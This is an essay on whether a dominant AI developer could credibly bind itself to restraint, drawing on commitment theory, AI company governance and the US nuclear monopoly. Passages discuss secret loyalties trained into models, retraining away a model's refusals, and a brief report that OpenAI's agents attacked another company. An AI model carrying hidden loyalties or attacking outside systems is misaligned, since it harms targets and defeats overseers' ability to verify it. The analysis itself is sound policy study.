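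Akimitsu gives some reason to think that such monopolies can be broken. Where figures exist, mineral reserves are spread more widely than refining is. Other countries could therefore build refineries, and so could a rich enough developer.

A dominant developer would probably stop depending on other people in stages. It might stop needing office workers years before it could do without chip factories and power stations. During those years, a few suppliers and governments could still make demands of it, though most people no longer could.

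## Whether a developer can be bound before it becomes dominant

While a developer still needs chip makers, governments and staff, it has good reason to promise to treat them well later. They would rely on that promise most once the developer no longer needed them. The victorious states that Ikenberry studied faced the same problem and tried to solve it with institutions. A developer could bind itself through contracts, voting rights or the training of its own models, and governments could also bind it by law.

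### When a promise stops holding

A promise restrains its maker only while the maker has more to lose than to gain by breaking it. Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if others have reason to expect its maker to keep it.

Suppose a developer promises never to cut off a government's access to its AI during a dispute, and agrees to pay a penalty of 15 if it does. Today, cutting off a government would win a concession worth 10. Breaking the promise would leave the developer 5 worse off, so it keeps its word. Some years later it is dominant, and the same action would win concessions worth 1,000, so it could pay the penalty and still be 985 better off.

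The expected penalty may also shrink. If the developer has become so powerful that a court has only a one-in-ten chance of collecting the 15, the expected penalty is 1.5. A penalty above 1,000 would solve the problem in theory, but a company that is not yet dominant may not own anything worth that much, and someone would still have to collect it.

### What a clean record proves

People might instead judge a developer by how it behaves before it becomes dominant. Suppose that restrained and aggressive developers are equally common, that restrained ones never misbehave early, and that one in five aggressive ones misbehaves early. Out of 100 developers, all 50 restrained ones and 40 of the 50 aggressive ones have a clean record. So a clean record raises the chance that a developer is restrained from 50% to only about 56% (50 out of 90).

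An aggressive developer that expected to become dominant would have good reason to behave well until then. If half of developers were aggressive and only one in fifty of those misbehaved early, a clean record would raise the chance that a developer is restrained from 50% to just 50.5%. Bad conduct is much more informative, because restrained developers never misbehave in this example, so one lapse proves that a developer is aggressive.

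A long record of restraint is stronger evidence if each episode offered a real temptation. An aggressive developer that gave in one time in five, independently on each occasion, would have a 33% chance of resisting five times in a row. Five episodes without a lapse would then raise the probability that a developer is restrained from 50% to about 75%. But a developer that is waiting for a bigger prize would resist all five for the same reason, so the episodes would not be independent. The developer's leaders might also change after the fifth episode.

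### How a state could back its word

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, is the most detailed attempt to apply the theory of credible commitment to advanced AI. If other countries feared that American AI would soon threaten their survival, they might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use such power. They use "restraint" narrowly, so a state that respects its rivals' survival counts as restrained even if it exploits them.

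They identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a country's behavior today may not predict how it will act once AI has made it far stronger, and penalties that deter it today may no longer do so, as with the jump from 10 to 1,000 in the example. The type-shift problem is that the country's aims may change. Voters replace presidents, and a president who had no wish to dominate anyone might start to want to when it became easy.

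A government can try to prove its intentions by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest sort these costly signals into four kinds, according to when the loss occurs and whether its size depends on the government's later conduct.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break |
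| Sunk cost | Now | None | Money spent on making AI systems follow rules |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Years of further spending on the same research |
| Reducible cost | Now | Recovers some or all of the cost | Valuable assets left with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs do little to reassure anyone. A state that hopes to gain 1,000 by dominating others will spend 15 to look harmless until it can dominate them. It may even be willing to spend more than a peaceful state would, because it has more to gain from avoiding an early war.

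A state can tie its hands with a promise if the penalty for breaking it would exceed the gain. Even an aggressive state would then keep the promise, though its rivals still couldn't tell whether it was aggressive. In Patell and Guest's formal model, rivals can infer a state's intentions from the promise only in the unusual case where an aggressive state would rather fight at once than make the promise and then either keep it or be penalized for breaking it. In practice, the penalty would mostly be a damaged reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments would have little power to punish a dominant United States.

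Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the United States could keep using the chips. But chips that seem valuable now might matter little to a country with superintelligence, and such a country might also take them back by force. To do that, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack.

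### Removing the option

A penalty would be unnecessary if a state could make itself unable to abuse its power. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state could build AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or it could train its systems to refuse such work even if their owner ordered it.

Developers do not yet know how to make an AI's refusals reliable. Rivals would also need to inspect the systems they knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking computing power across the whole country. Even an AI that refused to plan an attack could produce research that someone else turned into a weapon. And since AI systems help to build their successors, the refusal would have to carry over to each new generation. If it carried over perfectly, people might be unable to correct a badly chosen rule, and a tyrant could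 use the same method to entrench his own rules.

Patell and Guest also make even more speculative suggestions, such as weapons that fire only in response to an attack, and military data centres that lose power automatically if their owner strikes first. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept these today. For the near term, they suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for American AI systems, and giving Congress more say over the use of force, including covert action.

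Imperfect reassurance might still be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival counts being crushed as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 8, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 8%. It sees a 50% chance that decisive AI is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to crush the rival. Together these give a 10% chance of being crushed, so the rival attacks. If American measures cut the 40% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 7.5% and the rival waits. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the reassurance only has to last until then.

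Modest measures help keep the peace while others can still attack, because uncertainty makes those measures sufficient. They reveal less about what a developer would do once it was dominant, because that uncertainty would be gone.

### What changes when a company makes the promise

Patell and Guest concentrate on the government because it might buy a company's most powerful systems or come to work closely with the company. They add that foreign governments may see a company as part of the state whether or not it is. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American power.

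A company that isn't yet dominant can bind itself in ways a state can't, because courts have authority over the company. It can sign a contract that others can enforce, or give outsiders votes that it has no right to take back. It also trains its own models, so it can attempt a foreclosure guarantee without waiting for a legislature. But these commitments last only while the courts can still overrule the company.

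A company's aims can change quickly. Its board can replace the chief executive, investors can sell to people with other priorities, and a larger firm can buy it. A constraint that depends on the current leaders' sincerity may therefore fail even if they are sincere.

AI companies have already made several commitments that bear on how they would use great power. They differ mostly in who could enforce them.

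| Commitment | What it rules out or requires | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Rules out uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | No outsider directly | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Puts a charity in charge of appointing the company's directors | The charity's board, and two state attorneys general | OpenAI, subject to its agreements with the attorneys general |
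| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Lets independent trustees choose most directors | The trustees | Disputed, partly because some documents were unpublished |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Ruled out training stronger models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic, which dropped it in 2026 |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power | Anthropic, through training | Anthropic |
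| Windfall clause, proposed in 2020 | Would require a company to give away part of an enormous profit | Courts, if a company signed one | The parties to the contract |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company | Each company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody by law | The signatories |

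### OpenAI and the money it promised to give away

In its charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise would be real self-denial, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and nobody outside can make it act.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 created stronger legal checks. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, are the only public officials in the table with enforcement power. They negotiated some of these terms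 and can go to court over them.

After OpenAI's restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company it oversees, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. Formal power may not be enough either. The non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days.

The restructuring also removed a promise to limit investors' returns. From 2019, OpenAI had capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. If a $10 million stake had grown to $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received $4 billion. After the restructuring, investors held ordinary shares with no cap. The Foundation received a large stake, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years,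 so it still gains from OpenAI's success. But the cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become enormously rich, and the people it bound agreed to remove it before that happened.

A windfall clause would face the same danger. Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors proposed it in 2020 as a contract that a company signs while huge profits still look unlikely and the promise seems cheap. If a clause claimed 20% of any profit above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion today), a company that made a profit of $3.6 trillion would owe $480 billion. Unlike a fixed penalty of 15, the sum owed grows with the company's success, but so does the incentive to escape the contract. The clause also covers only money, so a developer could pay in full and still use its AI to control governments.

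### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to ensure that people without a financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. The trust doesn't forbid the company to do anything in particular. Anthropic says existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. In October 2026, the trustees included the chief executive of a global health charity and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve.

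In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. One of the trust's appointees left in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

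Anthropic's stock-market listing added another centre of power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that a company owned by seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public investors share the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote it even together. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the special share votes. If no four agree, its vote follows the split among the public shares.

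The trust holds a special share that lets it elect most of the board. It can also remove those directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can't dismiss Amodei directly. If he began to abuse his power, the trustees would have to find out and then either persuade the directors they elected to act or replace those directors. Under the rules in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised prospectus kept both the founders' voting majority and the trust's power over the board.

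It is less clear whether anyone can overrule the trust. loops found no way for shareholders to do so in the pre-listing certificate of incorporation, but suspected that the trust agreement contained one. That agreement was not public, and neither was a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders could remove the main check on themselves with their employees' support. Employees who disagreed could withhold that support, which gives them a useful power for now.

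The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, though he thinks its members seem better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The arrangement helps with the type-shift problem, since the trustees would not automatically change their minds if the founders did. It helps much less with power shift, because trustees with the formal authority to replace directors still need the company to obey them.

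Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Its status as a public benefit corporation legally allows directors to do this but doesn't require them to.

### Rules that Anthropic writes for itself

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace of AI development.

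Given the commitment problem, one would expect a voluntary pledge to end this way. As competition grew, a pause would have lost Anthropic more business, while breaking the pledge brought little beyond criticism. Anthropic still faces this pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

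A dominant Anthropic would by definition have a significant lead, so its old excuse for not pausing would no longer apply. The revised policy is therefore more relevant to dominance than it first appears. But Anthropic would judge for itself how far ahead it was and whether its safeguards were adequate, and it could rewrite the policy again.

Claude's constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic told Claude to refuse to help any person or group gain illegitimate power, even if the request came from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press could still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

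If training AI systems to refuse to help seize power works, it would block some of the ways a developer could do so. A chief executive who planned a coup would need help from systems that refused to give it, and their refusal wouldn't weaken as the potential gain grew, as the deterrent effect of a fine would. A slow rise to dominance would be harder for the systems to detect. A company that won every contract fairly might never make a request that looked like a seizure of power, even if governments ended up unable to refuse it anything.

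Anthropic can also remove the refusal by retraining Claude. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to take part in something wrong, but it should not resist retraining or shutdown. This is a sensible precaution against an AI with mistaken values, but it also means anyone who controlled training could produce a more obedient model and repeat the request. Anthropic says it has internal safeguards against such misuse, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. Outsiders would need to check both the safeguards and those models before relying on the rule.

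### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will host evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

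Evaluators working inside the company could help with verification. They might notice an undisclosed powerful model, or signs that somebody had tampered with a model's training. But if their contract lets the company remove them or forbid them to speak, they can't restrain it for long. They would be much more useful if they reported to a regulator that could stop the work.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it morally binding. The accord has no legal force, but even an audit overseen by a company's own board could embarrass a company that ignored its commitments. Today such embarrassment can lose a developer customers and staff, but a dominant developer would have less to fear from either loss.

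### Cotra's two laws

All these commitments leave much of the enforcement to the companies. Cotra proposes two laws that would bind developers from outside. Developers would have to sell the models they use internally, train them to obey the law, and have controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise.

She considered trying to keep several companies level instead, but thinks this would be hard to do. It could also make AI less safe, because a company with rivals close behind has less time to check whether its systems are under control.

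The duty to sell is meant to prevent a developer from gaining a secret lead. If a developer had to offer its best model to everyone, governments could use it to look for flaws in their own defences, and competitors could use it in their research. Much would depend on the terms, because a developer could set a price that only it could afford or forbid customers to use the model to build a competing one. The developer would probably also have far more chips. If it could run a hundred copies of the model for every one its government could run, it would have a hundred times as much AI labour, even though both had the same model.

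A company needs time to test a model before selling it, but may want to use it for research in the meantime. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a three-month testing period would leave customers behind the company by as much progress as now takes 30 months. Banning internal use during testing would close that gap, but would also slow the company's safety research.

Selling every model to everyone could be dangerous, since some buyers would want to use them for hacking or making weapons. Sharing the models only with several independent parties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would reduce that danger. But somebody would have to choose those parties, and a government allied with the developer might choose its own friends.

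Training models to obey the law seems more promising as a restraint on a developer that is already dominant, because it doesn't rely on a fine that the developer could afford to ignore. But these models would only refuse what the law forbids. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company with AI systems that work as engineers and follow any legal instruction. If no law forbids it, a manager can tell them to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models. To prevent this, the law would have to ban it specifically. A developer that operated worldwide would also have to decide whose law its models obeyed, and some governments' laws would require them to help with repression.

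A third party would have to verify that companies complied with both of Cotra's duties. To check the duty to sell, inspectors would need records of what each data centre was running, so that they knew about every model in use. To check the duty to obey the law, they would have to examine the models, their training data and the code that trained them. Davidson and colleagues warn that hidden loyalties may be very hard to detect, especially if the developer's technology is well ahead of the inspectors'. This is a reason to start inspections while outside experts can still understand the systems, and to give inspectors advanced AI from more than one company.

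Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards against a coup while seizing power. They still expect safeguards to help, because a leader can't remove all of them alone and may never consider a coup unless he sees a clear opportunity. They also think even powerful people have reason to agree to strong rules while it's unclear who would benefit from a coup. That reason weakens once one developer is clearly going to win, so they want the rules in place before AI can meaningfully help anyone planning a coup.

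## What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No law or treaty could have stopped it from using them to dictate terms to other countries, and it had shown at Hiroshima and Nagasaki that it was willing to drop them. Yet it did not attack the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare the start of the nuclear age with the possible arrival of superintelligence. How encouraging that comparison is about a dominant AI developer depends on why the United States held back.

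### A small arsenal that was hard to use

The American arsenal was tiny for most of this period. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official count, and *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by the environmental group NRDC, gives a higher one.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Total yield (megatons) | Bombs, NRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
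| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two counts probably differ only in their dates. Each NRDC figure is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. The NRDC's figure for 1948, for example, is 110, the average of the official figures of 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. The NRDC seems to have estimated end-of-year totals by assuming that the official ones were mid-year totals.

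The arsenal was less ready than even the lower count suggests. In early 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. *Tempting Fate* (2019), by the political scientist Paul Avey, describes other obstacles. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry the weapon, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could ready only two per day, so fifty bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Half the bombs would have missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized weapon to destroy the target.

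Few Americans knew any of this, and Soviet spies may have known more about it than most senators did. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

### The Baruch Plan

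In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Stalin could see that his side would lose most votes at the United Nations, so without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could punish him. He would also have had to admit inspectors and stop his own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. If they then decided to keep them, he would have had no bomb of his own. His proposal posed the same problem for the Americans, who would have had to disarm before they could check what a secretive dictatorship was doing.

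The United States showed restraint when it offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan, and few dominant powers have done anything similar. But the plan would have left it as the only country that knew how to build a bomb. It also kept testing its weapons, exploding two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 during the talks. If a dominant AI developer offered to put its systems under international control, other countries would likewise need to know what they had to give up before the developer gave up anything.

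### Calls for an ultimatum or a first strike

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a long-standing opponent of war, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, favoured striking first.

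The political scientist George Quester sets out the case for a preventive war against the Soviet Union in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). The argument is that fighting early with a few crude atomic bombs might have avoided a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Quester objects to the common assumption that the United States would "of course" never have considered it.

Suppose a preventive war would have killed 10 million people and a later war with hydrogen bombs 300 million. If the early war had removed the danger for good, it would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of the later war was above 10/300, or about 3%. With a 50% chance of removing the danger, the threshold would have been about 7%. Many people in the late 1940s thought another world war was much more likely than that. No such war happened, but that doesn't prove the risk was small.

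The historian Gentile reports that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that American leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended a national ideal. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, follows this thinking into the early 1950s. The title refers to the nuclear lead, which American strategists could by then see shrinking. People in government therefore knew that preventive war was an option and did not take it.

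### The bomb as a threat

Soviet leaders believed the Americans were using the bomb to intimidate them. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, later said that the bombs dropped on Japan had really been aimed at the Soviet Union. Stalin publicly dismissed nuclear weapons as something to frighten people with weak nerves, but privately ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

The clearest American attempt at a nuclear threat was half-hearted. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and waterways to the western sectors of Berlin. In July the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. None of the planes could carry a nuclear weapon, and the Soviets probably knew it. Avey finds that American officials made little effort to exploit the move.

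The Soviets were cautious throughout the Berlin crisis. They could have jammed the radar that guided the American airlift, but they helped manage the air traffic, and in May 1949 they lifted the blockade without getting what they wanted. Avey thinks fear of the bomb was one reason, though he admits there is little direct evidence of how Stalin weighed it in this crisis. He agrees with the historian David Holloway that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union slower to use force but also less willing to compromise, because it did not want to look frightened.

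Countries without nuclear weapons have often defied countries that had them. Avey counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear countries from 1945 to 2010, nearly as many as the 19 between non-nuclear countries. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that having more nuclear weapons than an opponent does not help a country extract political concessions. A threat to destroy a city over a minor dispute is hard to believe, and a weaker state can take care never to provoke a nuclear attack. An AI developer could make threats that were much easier to believe, such as shutting down one ministry's computers for a day, so the bomb's poor record as a bargaining tool gives little reason to expect those threats to fail.

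### Why the Americans did not go further

The clearest constraint on the United States was its fear for Western Europe. In 1948 it had the equivalent of two combat divisions in Germany, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in two to six months. They expected to retreat to Britain and the Suez Canal, bomb Soviet industry from there, and then raise an army to win Europe back. They did not think the bombs alone could win the war. The United States could badly damage the Soviet Union, but its allies would have suffered as a result.

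The shortage of bombs tightened this constraint. The United States built seven bombs in 1946, four in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. The shortage was partly a choice, since a government determined to keep its monopoly would have tried to build faster from the start. But reactor trouble and the departure of many wartime scientists also slowed the work, so low output does not prove that the government lacked ambition.

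Moral aversion is the explanation closest to restraint. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (1999) observes that fear of retaliation cannot explain why countries did not use nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. She argues that a growing belief that using them was wrong made their use less likely, though other factors also mattered. Truman seems to have shared that belief. In July 1948 he told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women and children. But in September he approved a policy of being ready to use it, and he told his defence secretary that he would use it if he had to.

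Other officials rejected such scruples. In June 1948 the Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, said that losing a war because humanitarian feeling had ruled out the bomb would be the greatest disservice to civilisation in history. *Hiroshima and the origins of the nuclear taboo* (Tannenwald, 2009) opens with his remark. Tannenwald also accepts that the belief that nuclear weapons should not be used was not yet a taboo at first, when people still argued about it openly. Her four main cases in *The Nuclear Taboo* are Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, so they leave out most of the years of the monopoly.

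*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces the origins of the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Peace movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons pushed for it, while the American government resisted it for years because it wanted to be free to rely on the bomb. A president who obeys such a rule because he believes in it is showing restraint, whereas fear of condemnation is an external constraint. Public opinion could have affected Truman in both ways. Weaker countries today can take some encouragement from this history, because countries without the bomb helped create a norm that the strongest country opposed, though it took many years to form.

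The Americans also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets might need twenty years. As late as July 1949 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first one the next month. A government that puts off a decision because it expects to have more time has not given up the option of acting, so such a delay counts as neither restraint nor constraint.

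The years after 1949 are a better test, because by then the Americans had far more bombs (299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952) and knew that their lead was shrinking. They still did not attack. NSC 68, a policy paper written for Truman in 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also judged that an attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, since the Red Army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Moral and practical reasons both weighed against attacking, so this case doesn't show which was stronger.

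Stalin did not credit the Americans with restraint, even after four years in which they alone had the bomb and did not attack the Soviet Union. After the first Soviet test, he remarked that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have tried their bomb on his country.

### Bostrom's reasons for leaving power unused

Nick Bostrom uses this history in *Superintelligence* (2014) to ask whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would take over the world. He lists five reasons why a human organisation might not: limited ambitions, decision-making that does not aim for the best expected result, uncertainty, the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together, and the drawbacks of a takeover. He thinks these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI acting for itself less than they would a human organisation. A human developer using such an AI would fall somewhere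 between the two.

The United States held back mainly because world conquest by nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people and might not have worked. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in 1945 and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Avey's evidence supports the second reader, since he judges that an atomic attack before 1949 would have done no more damage than the German invasion. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. That country would not have the main reason the United States had for holding back.

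Good advice would also remove much of the uncertainty. Truman did not know when the Soviets would get the bomb, and his planners lacked detailed information about targets. Leaders hesitate before irreversible steps that nobody has tried, and revolutions have often disappointed the people who started them. But a reliable adviser would not always recommend caution. If an adviser had told Truman in 1946 that the monopoly would end in three years, the case for an ultimatum would have looked stronger.

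Bostrom observes that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. On average the gamble breaks even, but extra territory is worth less to a state that already has plenty. If the value of territory rises with the square root of its size, the gamble is worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, compared with 1 for keeping what the state has. The United States behaved much like this after 1945. It was already the richest country in the world, and it sent most of its soldiers home. But this argument for restraint doesn't apply when a takeover carries no risk. Even a developer with limited ambitions might suppress its rivals to protect its position, as Layne expects of hegemons.

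The problem of conspiracy barely arose in the American case, because the bomb belonged to an elected government that already ruled the country. Bostrom illustrates this problem with a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could turn on the remaining fifteen. Everyone therefore has reason to keep to the existing rules. A chief executive with loyal AI systems would have no such partners to worry about.

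Rules that people follow regardless of the payoff would be the most likely to last, because easier conquest and better forecasts give nobody a reason to abandon them. The American ideal of never striking first was one such rule, and Truman's horror of killing women and children may have been another. But both rules are about violence, and an AI developer might take control without any. Bostrom doubts that there would be a convincing moral objection to using a temporary lead to persuade countries to disarm and accept a fair world government. To hold back, a developer who could do that would need a different scruple, against ruling people who had not agreed to it. American leaders of the time seem to have felt that scruple less strongly. By the late 1940s, their government was already secretly trying to replace other countries' governments.

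## What leading AI companies have done with their advantages

No AI company has been as far ahead of everyone else as the United States was in nuclear weapons in 1945. But several have had brief advantages over their competitors or customers, and had to decide how to use them. For each case, we can ask what advantage the company had, what it did, whether competition, law, reputation or profit could explain the choice, and who gained.

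### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in important software. An attacker with such a model could have broken into banks or power companies before anyone knew they were vulnerable. Madhavi Singh writes in the online publication ProMarket that Anthropic had developed the model in secret and that a leak from the company's own website system revealed it.

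Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to the model so that they could repair their software first, and did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. OpenAI and Meta are not among the named partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.

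Anthropic chose the recipients itself, after talks with its partners, the security industry and the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairing a widely used program makes everyone who installs the update safer, including people who paid nothing. Such repairs are close to the kind of public good that Kindleberger expected a leader to provide. But the partners gained more than the public, because they could check their own systems months before anyone else.

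Anthropic also benefited from the project. It charged partners $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage, or about $500,000 each if some 200 organisations shared it equally. That figure is based on Anthropic's own prices, so the usage probably cost the company less to provide. The project also brought Anthropic closer to large companies that might buy its other models.

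Withholding the model was not much of a sacrifice for Anthropic, because a general release would have risked lawsuits and a ruined reputation if criminals had used it. Anthropic could have exercised greater power by exploiting the flaws itself, for example to spy on competitors. But that would have been a crime, and fear of prosecution is enough to explain why a company would not do it.

Singh worries about the partnership because some of its members compete with one another, and companies outside it have to defend themselves without the best tool available. She warns that the partnership could breach antitrust law and wants regulators to make sure it does not become cover for a cartel.

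Anthropic did not keep full control over who used these models. After it released the successor, Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. Anthropic then limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations.

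Anthropic also expected its lead to be short, predicting in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Ikenberry expects restraint to benefit a leader in this situation.

### The limits on Astra

OpenAI soon faced a similar decision. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company disclosed early evidence on 18 August that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level, and on 3 September it began releasing it. Only a small group of testers got the full hacking abilities, and the version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

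Anthropic had withheld a whole model, while OpenAI sold access to most of its model's abilities and blocked the rest. OpenAI therefore gave up less revenue, and ordinary customers got a better product sooner. Security researchers outside the chosen group could not use the blocked abilities, even though they had legitimate uses for them. OpenAI had written its own framework and could have changed it, but ignoring its highest warning level would have been embarrassing, particularly because OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company that summer.

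The two companies have different leaders and often disagree in public, yet they restricted dangerous hacking abilities in much the same way. This suggests that they acted more because of their situation than because of their character. Both had a product that could do great harm, and both answered to courts, customers and a government.

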